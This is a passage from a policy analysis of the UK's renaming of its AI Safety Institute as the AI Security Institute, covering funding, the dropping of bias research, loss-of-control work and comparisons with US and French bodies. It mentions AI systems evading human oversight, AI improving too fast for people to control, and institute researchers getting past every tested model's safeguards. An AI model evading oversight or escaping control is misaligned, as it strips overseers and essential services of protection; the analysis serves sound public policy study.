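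Cyber security has nevertheless been prominent in the institute's recent output. Its home page leads with a comparison of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the leading companies' closed models. The institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Both open models are Chinese, so the work fits Kyle's instruction to test models wherever they come from. He had said that the government could not discuss such results in public, but the institute published these. Testing open models was not a new idea in 2025, since the approach of February 2024 already included openly released systems.

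### Staff and money

The institute grew steadily before and after it was renamed. It had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of that year. By 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff. If the government had wanted to use the new name to hide the closure of safety research, it would probably have let the number fall. Staff could still have shifted towards work on cyber threats and crime without changing the total, and the institute does not publish a count for each team.

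Funding is harder to compare, because the original taskforce's £100 million also had to cover industrial duties that the institute did not inherit. In the founding paper, ministers promised the institute the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, provided it could show it needed the money. The AI Security Institute now reports a budget of £66 million a year and says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants. There is no sign in these figures that ministers withdrew the long-term commitment when they changed the name.

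The autumn 2026 Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This came on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. Officials did not give a separate figure for the institute, whose share may be small.

### The report that loss of control had gone

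In February 2025, Kyle told Parliament that the new name matched what the team had always concentrated on. But Meyer wrote in Fortune the same month that the institute was no longer watching societal risks and no longer appeared to focus on "AI running amok".

Meyer had a good reason to think so. His article first appeared at 12:01 a.m. London time on 14 February, before Kyle spoke in Munich, so his main evidence was probably the press release. In it, the UK government named only risks from people who misuse AI and did not mention AI systems that escape human control. Meyer asked Hogarth why the institute had stopped working on the subject, but reported no answer.

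Kyle contradicted this reading in his speech later that day, when he included loss of control among the dangers that the institute studied. In his letter to Onwurah ten days later, Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on dangers that come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. He wrote that the country could not afford to ignore these dangers, and he repeated the passage in his written statement to both Houses.

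The institute's later conduct is stronger evidence than a minister's praise, since a minister can praise research that he intends to cut. The May 2025 agenda included autonomous systems, and the trends report had a chapter on loss of control. In March 2026, a parliamentarian asked how the department defined loss of control. Narayan (2026), a junior technology minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that many experts took the possibility seriously and that the institute was researching it. Meyer's inference was wrong, and so was his suggestion that all work on societal risks had ended.

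The department's press officers left out the part of the institute's work that the public most associated with the old name, while Kyle described it at length to an audience of defence officials and foreign ministers. The omission shows how ministers wanted newspapers to present the change. A reader who saw only the press release would have concluded that the institute's work had changed far more than it had.

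### Bias research and its critics

Kyle's claim that the team had "always" concentrated on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime was not true, because its founding priorities included "biased outputs and reasoning". The claim was closer to the truth by February 2024, when the institute described its work on society without mentioning bias. In Munich he said that the scientists were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", but the researchers who compared careers advice for richer and poorer teenagers had to make such a decision before they could count anything.

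Ministers used slightly different words each time they distanced the institute from research on bias. In the press release, the institute "will not focus" on bias. In the written statement, its work "doesn't centre on" bias, which describes the present and leaves room for an occasional study. None of the wording forbids such research, but a civil servant choosing the next project would have understood that a study like the one on careers advice was no longer welcome.

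Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research organisation in London, was the most prominent critic. He said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope, and that it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan to deal with it. He pointed to scandals over biased automated systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI. Kyle could not easily dismiss this argument, since he had said in Munich that businesses would use AI only if they trusted it. Birtwistle's employer also had a particular interest in the matter, because officials had named it in the founding paper among the bodies whose work would inform the new institute's research on society.

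Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, told The Independent that if the government stopped asking what data companies use to train their models, it would leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms.

Kyle replied that the Fairness Innovation Challenge and his department's work on AI assurance dealt with bias. This answers the charge that the government had abandoned the subject altogether, but neither programme replaced the institute's work on it. The institute tests frontier models, often before release, and bias in one of them can reach every product that other companies build on it. Someone checking a single recruitment tool would find the problem later, and only in that tool.

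The reply also depended on the department continuing to exist. Burnham abolished it in July 2026, which ended the arrangement Kyle had described to Parliament, though individual schemes may have continued. The four AI principles he put forward that November do not mention bias or discrimination. On present evidence, the critics were right that bias would no longer be among the government's main concerns about advanced AI.

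Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, had a different concern, which was the defence work. Khlaaf (2025) welcomed signs that the British institute might examine AI in national security. She argued that attackers can exploit weaknesses in frontier models and that an adversary might extract sensitive training data from them. Armed forces that relied on such models could therefore make a country less secure. She feared that officials would carry out superficial checks "under the banner of security" and approve systems that were not ready, and she argued that tests had to be independent of industry partnerships.

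Khlaaf wanted the institute to do more security work of a demanding kind, and the new name did not trouble her. Her point about independence has some merit, because ministers announced the renaming and the agreement with Anthropic in the same press release, and the institute later formed partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. However, its researchers had found ways past the safeguards of every model they tested. The institute also does not certify any system as safe, which makes it harder for a company or ministry to treat its tests as approval.

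### The warnings of late 2026

Loss of control moved to the centre of government policy in the autumn of 2026. On 12 October ministers announced measures against AI risks, which the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes. They included:

- work by the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre on how the government should respond to serious incidents involving AI agents;
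- a review of how organisations could identify and report near misses as well as actual incidents;
- possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight;
- wider use of AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems, after two pilot schemes had helped to find and fix more than a thousand.

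Officials worried about agents because an incident involving them could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Most of the measures were still proposals, and ministers had promised only to "explore" changes to the bill. But they were now treating loss of control as a practical matter for emergency planners and cyber security law. Narayan, by then AI minister, told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control.

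The institute went further on 29 November, when it sent Burnham a four-page letter signed by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (AI Security Institute, 2026; de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham made the letter public the following day. He read out two passages to the Liaison Committee, a committee of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. Byrne (2026), a member of the committee, published a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

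In the first passage the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go and whether it would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. In the second they concluded, again with great uncertainty, that unless something changed, AI might improve too quickly for people to supervise and control it. A third passage appears in a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). There the directors say that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

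In Byrne's transcript, Burnham himself says that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", after reading the first passage from the directors' letter. Reuters attributes this widely reported phrase to the letter, but the sentences Burnham quoted from the directors were more guarded.

The directors' letter to the prime minister is the clearest evidence that the institute still worked on the problem most closely associated with its old name. It cannot prove that the subject had the same weight throughout 2025, because rapid progress in AI gave the directors new reasons for concern. But officials had raised the same specific worry three years earlier in the founding paper, where they wrote that the institute might track whether people could use AI systems to create more powerful ones, "which may lead to rapid advancements".

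Burnham then expanded the institute's work. It would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offer its expertise to other countries and to companies that wanted independent evaluation of their models. He also credited Sunak with "establishing the AI Security Institute", though Sunak had launched it as the AI Safety Institute.

### How well each name fits the work

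Kyle was largely right that the work would continue, but that continuity undermines his argument that the institute needed a more accurate name. All six areas of the 2025 agenda fall within the government's broad 2023 definition of AI safety. If "security" has its 2023 meaning of protecting AI systems from attack, the new name covers very little of the agenda. The name fits better if "security" means protecting the country from serious danger, as in Kyle's broader usage, although the research on schools and sycophancy still fits poorly.

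Another argument for the new name is that it described part of the institute's work more accurately. Few members of the public read the definitions in policy papers, and many would expect a "security" institute to deal with weapons, hackers and criminals. These subjects had dominated the institute's early results, and Hogarth said that the focus had been on security from the start. But the case for changing the name was no stronger in February 2025 than it had been a year before, and the institute was about to take on a team for societal resilience, which made the new name less apt.

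The institute's work did narrow, mainly on bias. Ministers did not have to halt a large programme, because the institute had already turned towards psychological effects and persuasion in February 2024. They made a gradual shift official and hard to reverse. The public disclaimer helps explain the renaming more than the amount of research it ended does, because ministers went out of their way to reject work that had already become marginal. Similar language was then coming from Washington, which is relevant to the separate question of whom ministers expected to please.

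The remaining explanation is decoupling, in which an organisation changes its outward form but not its work. This describes most of what happened. Research on loss of control and on society, for example, continued under new headings. But the criminal misuse team and the closer ties with Dstl were practical changes. Organisations that decouple also usually hide the continuity in their work, and Kyle did not. The renaming is best understood as a large change in presentation, with a modest expansion of work on crime and defence and the formal end of a small programme on bias.

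Ministers soon went back to the word "safety". On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Burnham would put "AI safety" at the top of the G20's agenda and seek a "Manchester Compact" on the subject. He asked the AI Security Institute to prepare the standards.

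## Imitation of the United States

On the evening before Kyle's speech, American reporters were already connecting the new name with Washington. Axios (2025) cited unnamed sources saying that Britain was about to replace "safety" with "security", and also noted the Trump administration's plans to move away from safety as a primary goal. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) presents the change as a sign that the administration was winning over its allies. Kyle had not yet spoken, so the reporters were interpreting the timing and an advance press release.

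Imitation is one way Washington could have influenced British ministers. Their institute had a wide and debatable purpose, and they could not know which approach to AI would succeed. The United States, which had the most successful AI companies, then changed its stance. On this account, ministers took the change as a sign of where policy was heading and, without being asked, copied what was easiest to copy.

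The uncertainty was real, partly because the institute's remit was so broad. In Munich, Kyle also cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose latest model had startled the industry that January, as proof of how sudden and unpredictable innovation could be.

Britain may not have needed a foreign model for its institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, and Britain often helped to set them up. The best-known AI institute was already in the British minister's own department, so he had little reason to look abroad for a successful one to copy. The United States more plausibly influenced the government's general attitude to AI, including the words ministers used about it.

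### What Washington had decided by 14 February

When Kyle spoke, Trump had been president for 25 days and had done more to end Joe Biden's AI policy than to replace it. On his first day, he revoked Biden's 2023 executive order. The order had required AI developers to give the government their safety test results before releasing new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. It also contained protections in areas affecting civil liberties (Fortune, 2025).

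On 23 January Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that American AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He made it national policy to sustain the country's "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. His advisers were to review everything officials had done under Biden's order and suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. They also had 180 days, until late July, to write an action plan.

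The January order does not contain the word "safety", and it uses "security" only in the phrase "national security". It also does not mention the US institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on 5 February after about a year. She had reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let her staff test models before release. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reports that the administration's plans for the institute were still unclear.

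British ministers could therefore see what the new administration disliked, particularly after Vice President JD Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris on 11 February, but it was much harder to see what it wanted instead. Fortune reported that Vance preferred the phrase "AI opportunity", though nobody in London proposed putting "opportunity" in the institute's name.

### Britain changed its name first

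The US institute kept its name for another 109 days after Kyle renamed the British one, and the American choice of a new name was unsettled until very late. At the end of May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported, citing two sources, that the administration intended to use the name in its title. The body kept largely the same responsibilities in an early draft of the press release. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

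Given this sequence, Kyle could not have copied the American name, because it did not yet exist. The sequence also makes it less likely that British officials learned privately of an American plan to drop "safety" and copied it in advance. If the planned American name still included "safety" in late May, the Americans had probably not decided by February to drop it.

The sequence of events would even allow for British influence on the United States. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (US Department of Commerce, 2025) directed the renamed centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre would evaluate foreign as well as American systems, and develop its methods with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies. Kyle had announced a similar combination of subjects and partners in February.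 However, Lutnick did not credit Britain, and any government that wanted to keep testing AI while avoiding social questions might have arrived at the same list. He also told the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a task with no British counterpart.

Lutnick's explanation shows that the word "security" carried some political risk in Washington too. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards. But in the next sentence he used the term himself, saying that AI systems must remain secure to America's own national security standards. He objected to what he thought the previous administration had done in the name of security.

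Commentators disagreed about how much the American name change meant. Whitford (2025), in *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role*, found that the work had not changed dramatically and attributed the new name to Republicans' aversion to "safety", a word they associated with burdensome regulation. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. They pointed to OpenAI's March proposal to "reimagine" the institute as a single front door to government for AI companies. In their analysis of 10,068 public comments on the American action plan, about 94% of civil society respondents emphasised safety, responsible AI and the public interest, whereas 41% of submissions from large technology companies favoured faster development.

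Whitford's view has held up better on testing. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that companies had not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Carvão and colleagues' view of the centre's purpose was better supported, because Lutnick had openly made it an advocate for American industry abroad. Both governments had stopped using the word "safety" but kept testing models. If either copied that approach from the other, the dates make it more likely that the United States copied Britain.

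### Copying a stance

Kyle could still have copied the new administration's attitude, and some of his Munich speech sounds as if he had. He rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and said the institute's testing was neither a barrier to market access nor a "blocker to innovation".

The night before, Axios and Bloomberg Law both quoted an even more American-sounding line from Kyle, that AI was a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress". Bloomberg Law attributed the words to the press release, but they appear neither in the speech nor in the release that UK government officials published on 14 February. Someone may have cut the line, or it may have come from a separate notice. Either way, the published texts are milder than the material on which the reporters based their first conclusions.

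The government's enthusiasm for growth can be explained without American influence, since Starmer launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan a week before Trump took office. The disclaimer about bias and freedom of speech is stronger evidence of imitation, because Kyle could have justified the word "security" by talking about weapons and hackers alone.

Trump and Kyle used "bias" differently. Trump's January order concerned ideology, meaning political or social views that developers might build into their systems. Kyle spoke of "bias or discrimination", which covers the kind of unequal treatment that the institute's researchers had measured in their study of career advice. Taken literally, the two positions even conflict, because a government that wants AI free from ideological bias needs somebody to decide what counts as bias, and Kyle said that his scientists did not make such decisions.

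He disowned a line of research that Trump's officials might have regarded as part of a social agenda, but he did not offer to test models for political slant or accuse anyone of social engineering. The other half of the disclaimer, on freedom of speech, has no parallel in the January order, but it matches a complaint about censorship that was common among Republicans and that Lutnick repeated in June.

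The disclaimer therefore resembles a reply to American objections more than a copy of American policy. Ministers tend to repeat another government's position when they admire it, and are more likely to deny having done what that government dislikes when they fear its disapproval. This is not decisive, since Kyle may also have had British critics in mind, but the disclaimer is better evidence for dependence, or for an attempt to reassure Washington, than for imitation.

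Kyle also left out much of what made the American position distinctive, so if he was copying the administration, he was very selective. He kept loss of control among the institute's subjects, and he spoke of "the democratic world rallying together to maintain our leadership in AI" rather than one country's dominance.

### The French institute

France had a body with "security" in its name two weeks before Britain did. On 31 January 2025, Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, inaugurated the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). Two parts of the French state lead it: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, and the Directorate General for Enterprise, which is responsible for business policy.

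INESIA has no legal personality, according to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*. It coordinates four existing organisations: the national cyber security agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation. LNE (2025) lists INESIA's tasks as evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models and supporting regulation.

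INESIA has several advantages over anything in Washington as a possible model for Kyle. It existed by the time the UK institute was renamed, its English name included the word "security", and its leadership combined national security with economic policy, as Kyle did in Munich. British ministers could have heard about it at the Paris summit, which the French government hosted.

The French *sécurité* can mean either "safety" or "security", so the shared word is weaker evidence than it seems. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, for example, uses *sécurité* in its French name. LNE wrote that France was joining a network of AI safety institutes in order "to promote safety, inclusivity and trust", so the French were not rejecting safety when they chose the word. Kyle also did not mention INESIA in his speech or in his written statement to Parliament.

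He could have taken the phrase "AI security" from within the British government, which already had a Laboratory for AI Security Research. Officials named the laboratory in the press release as one of the institute's partners.

A looser kind of imitation, in which the UK followed a trend across several countries, does not explain why Kyle chose "security". ITIF (2025), an American technology policy think tank, wrote on the day of the announcement that China, France and the United States were all concentrating more on the adoption of AI, which raised doubts about the British institute's relevance. ITIF thought the new name did little to remove those doubts. British ministers may well have noticed the same trend, but a government that emphasised adoption would be more likely to choose a name with "innovation" or "opportunity" in it.

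### Did the names converge?

If governments were copying one another, the names of their AI institutes should have become more alike over the following two years. The table compares six countries and the international network they all belong to. The third column gives the month when each name was in use or when a government announced it.

| Country or body | Early February 2025 | Latest name | "Safety" in the name |
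|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (November 2026) | Dropped |
| United States | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (May 2026) | Dropped |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | The same (summer 2026) | Never used in English |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | The same (summer 2026) | Kept |
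| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | The same (summer 2026) | Kept |
| Australia | No institute of its own | AI Safety Institute (announced November 2025) | Newly chosen |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (from December 2025) | Dropped |

In early February 2025, four of the five national institutes in the table had "safety" in their English names. By 2026, three of six did. Japan and South Korea had also founded institutes with "safety" in their names in 2024, so the word was close to a standard label when Kyle dropped it. None of the other countries in the table later adopted the British word or the American one, and Australia chose "safety" after Britain and the United States had dropped it.

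Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" but replaced it differently, so the names became less alike. This is the pattern of compliance without much convergence that Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge found in British public bodies. The name changes are poor evidence of copying, which should produce similar names.

The network's new name is a partial exception. Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, and its mission statement (2024) describes them as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices". They changed the name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain also became the network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.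 MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* presents the change as part of a trend.

The network certainly had a practical reason to change its name. After June 2025, neither the American nor the British member was called a safety institute, and some members had never had one. The new title describes methods that all of them used, and contains neither "safety" nor "security". It looks like wording the members could agree on, including an American administration that disliked the old term. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) shows that the Canadian and Singaporean institutes still had "safety" in their names when the members met in Seoul the following summer. They could evidently cooperate with the Americans without renaming themselves.

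### Washington returns to testing in 2026

American policy moved back towards safety in the spring of 2026. If British ministers had moved away from safety in 2025 in imitation of Washington, one would expect them to move back too.

Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, caused the American change. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The centre had been running such tests all along, so the change was mostly in the White House's attitude.

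Officials in Washington were now considering a policy similar to Britain's. The New York Times, quoted in Platformer, reported that a formal American review of new models might resemble one being developed in Britain. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) describes the American plan as "modeled after Britain's approach". The institute had good standing in Washington because it was the only body outside the United States with early access to Mythos, as *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) points out.

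The comparison needs some caution. The New York Times described a British system in which several government bodies made sure that models met safety standards, but the institute does not certify models and cannot stop a release. The Americans also had a precedent at home. Axios noted that many of the ideas under discussion came from the Biden order that Trump had revoked, and one of its sources said that a plan for the Pentagon to test AI systems before government agencies used them predated Mythos.

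Trump signed the resulting order on 2 June. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a process with several parts:

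- Officials develop a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models.
- The director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners.
- Developers and officials together choose which partners receive early access.

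Participation is voluntary, and Trump expressly ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licensing system. In both respects the American arrangement resembled the one Britain had operated since 2023, but it put an intelligence agency in charge and concentrated on cyber capabilities, whereas the British institute's programme is broader. The order came sixteen months after Kyle's announcement. Its title contains "security", the word Kyle preferred, and its text does not use the word "safety".

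The US government moved towards Britain's existing policy on testing. Britain did not have to change that policy in response, because the institute had never stopped examining models before release. The institute also kept its name.

British ministers' language changed only in the autumn. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given on 12 October, Narayan (2026) called the safety of the British public a "non-negotiable priority" and promised to legislate wherever necessary. The speech came more than four months after Trump's order, and the promise of legislation went beyond anything in that order. Narayan referred to the extraordinary predictions that AI companies and their employees had made "in recent weeks". Those warnings and the arrival of a new prime minister in July fit the timing better than a delayed imitation of Washington does.

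The British government was also struggling to agree internally on how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) says the institute was treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. The government could not have settled these disagreements about what Britain should do next by copying an American order that left participation to the companies.

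The United States still mattered to the institute's daily work. On 12 October, Narayan confirmed that the institute's scientists were evaluating the latest models, and the Cabinet Office added that this followed work with leading AI developers and the US government.

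## Dependence on Washington and on American AI companies

The testing that Narayan confirmed in October 2026 had only recently resumed after an interruption. In September, White House officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had examined them, but later dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The officials could interfere because the institute has no legal right to see a model before its release, and most of the companies it relies on are American. Even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, belongs to an American group.

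Kyle may have feared something similar in February 2025 and dropped the word "safety" to prevent it. This would be coercive isomorphism, in which an organisation adapts to those it depends on. The explanation has four steps: Britain needed something, Americans could withhold it, British ministers saw a sign that "safety" displeased them, and the ministers removed the word in response. There is good evidence for the first two steps and much less for the last two. The American government and American companies could also withhold different things, and had different reasons to care about the institute.

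### What Washington could withhold

Britain depended on the American government for much more than AI. The United States was its largest single trading partner and closest intelligence ally. On 10 February 2025, four days before Kyle's speech, Trump ordered 25% tariffs on steel and aluminium from every country. The institute had also agreed with the US institute in April 2024 to test models jointly, and they did so later that year with new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. After Elizabeth Kelly left the US institute on 5 February, British officials could not be sure that this work would continue.

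The Americans were complaining mainly about regulation. In Paris, Vance called for rules that "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it", according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump*. Trump had told the World Economic Forum in January that European fines on American technology companies were "a form of taxation". A British minister who wanted to avoid a quarrel would have concluded from these remarks that he should not regulate or fine American companies, but the institute had no power to do either. Kyle's assurance in Munich that testing was no "barrier to market access" addressed the complaint more directly than the new name did.

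Many journalists that winter explained the changes in British AI policy as part of an effort to align with the new US administration, avoid tariffs and keep good relations. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* reports this interpretation but adds no testimony from anyone involved.

Dependence on Washington cannot have been enough on its own to cause the name change, because Canada depends on American trade far more than Britain does and its institute is still called a safety institute. Trump had threatened Canada's economy and talked of annexing it, so a Canadian minister who made a gesture to please him would have suffered politically at home. Starmer was trying to build a friendly relationship with Trump, so small concessions carried less political risk for him. Still, Canada's example shows that a government could ignore the administration's dislike of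 the word "safety".

### What the companies could withhold

Kyle acknowledged the institute's dependence on AI companies when he announced its new name, saying its work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships with the companies" at the frontier. According to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee had raised concerns in 2024 about reports that the institute could not get access to some models before release, although developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit to provide it.

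The companies can refuse to give the institute early access to their models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee that they will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

This dependence gave ministers a strong reason to reassure the companies, and Kyle did so, saying that "US companies have shown the lead in taking security risks seriously". But it gave ministers little reason to drop the word "safety". The companies had made their promises at the AI Safety Summit and had worked with the AI Safety Institute for more than a year. Anthropic, which signed an agreement with the British government on the day of the renaming, presents itself as a company devoted to AI safety. Companies that disliked official testing were more likely to worry about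 delays, leaks and new legal duties than about the institute's name.

American AI companies may have had an indirect interest in the institute's name. They also wanted the new administration's favour, and could have found it easier to cooperate with a foreign body whose name did not irritate the White House. This is plausible, but it would mean the companies were passing on Washington's preferences, and the pressure still came from the American government.

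### The delayed AI bill

Reports that ministers changed course to suit Washington are more specific about a planned law than about the institute's name. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), explains that Labour made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative programme.

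Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reports that the bill would have required companies to give their models to the institute for testing. The government had published a milder plan for the institute in its reply to a report by MPs. Ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on binding rules. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that they also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role" with developers. Either plan would have given the institute a basis in law, but only compulsory testing would have ended its reliance on developers' goodwill.

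In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers were delaying publication of the bill until at least the summer to please the Trump administration. According to TechRepublic, the newspaper's sources were anonymous figures in the Labour Party. Computing also attributed the repeated delays to fear of an American backlash. The law firm Lewis Silkin took the same view in *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), but it expressly relied on the Guardian, and Computing probably did too, so the three accounts are little stronger evidence than one. Party insiders may well have known why ministers hesitated, though some would also have had reason to embarrass a government retreating from a manifesto promise.

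Washington's influence cannot explain the whole delay. The law firm Lewis Silkin had understood that the bill would appear by the end of 2024, before Trump took office. Some of the slippage may have come after his election in November, but a new government can also miss deadlines for domestic reasons. Later in 2025 Kyle decided to prepare a broader bill that would also cover copyright, the subject of a domestic dispute between AI developers and the creative industries. That delayed legislation by at least another year, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*.

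Ministers' public answers changed more slowly than their plans. On 31 March 2025, when an MP asked about regulatory powers for the institute, the junior technology minister Feryal Clark said the government still intended to legislate on the most powerful AI systems. In July, asked about statutory powers, Clark said existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave the House of Lords a similar answer in October. "Most AI systems" leaves room for a law on frontier models, but neither minister promised the institute the powers it lacked.

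No such law existed by December 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it when Rough wrote in October. That month the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises the clause for giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Byrne's committee began to examine the proposed protections (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Part of the original bill may therefore become law as part of a cyber security act. Ministers now wanted international agreement before a dedicated AI law, and planned to seek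 it through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

If the Guardian's sources were right, ministers were weighing American reactions to their AI policy in the same month that Kyle changed the name, which makes American influence on the name more likely. But ministers had already postponed a law that American companies had far more reason to oppose, so it is unclear why they also needed a new name. One possible explanation is that other governments would hear about a new name announced in Munich, but would learn of the delay only if somebody leaked it. The delay also left the institute dependent on voluntary access, which gave ministers more reason to make it look unthreatening.

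### An order, a complaint or a guess

American influence on the name could have taken three forms, each of which would leave different evidence. An American official might have asked for the change and threatened consequences if Britain refused. Officials might have complained about "safety" without asking for anything in particular. Or British ministers might have guessed that the Americans would dislike the name and changed it before they objected, which is called anticipatory compliance.

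| Form of influence | What would have happened | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | An American official asks Britain to rename the institute and links the request to trade, intelligence or joint testing | A letter, a record of a meeting, a draft agreement or testimony from someone present |
| Informal pressure | American officials complain about AI safety bodies and leave Britain to decide what to do | British notes of the complaint, or similar complaints to other governments with safety institutes |
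| Anticipatory compliance | British officials predict an objection and change the name before anyone raises one | Advice to Kyle about likely American reactions, with no earlier message from Washington |

Kyle did not mention an American request in his speech, his letter to Onwurah or his written statement. He gave a different account in an interview filmed before the speech and distributed by Brooksl: "I want to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing." He said he had worked with the institute for the six or seven months since his appointment and had seen what it did. This could explain why he waited until 2025, since a new minister needs time to learn that an organisation's name is misleading. It does not explain why he reached that conclusion in the week of the Paris summit. Politicians' accounts of their own motives are also weak evidence.

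An American official could have made a request privately, by telephone or at a summit, so ministers' silence is only weak evidence that there was no order or complaint. The advice that civil servants gave Kyle before 14 February and the earlier drafts of his announcement would be much better evidence. The case for American influence would be strong, even without a request, if these documents discussed how the White House would receive the word "safety", and much weaker if they discussed only British public opinion and the institute's programme.

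Anticipatory compliance is the most likely of the three forms because it requires the least to have happened. Vance had publicly criticised the preoccupation with safety, and British ministers could have guessed what Washington wanted. An order is the least likely, because a senior American official would have had to care about the name of a small foreign research body in the first 25 days of a new administration that had not yet decided what to call its own institute. But if ministers acted on a guess and never wrote it down, outsiders could not distinguish this from no American influence at all. Anticipatory compliance survives as an explanation partly because little direct evidence would be expected even if it were true.

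### Testing every country's models and studying loss of control

In Munich, Kyle told the institute to test models from every country and kept its research on loss of control. Both decisions seem odd for a minister who was trying to please the United States.

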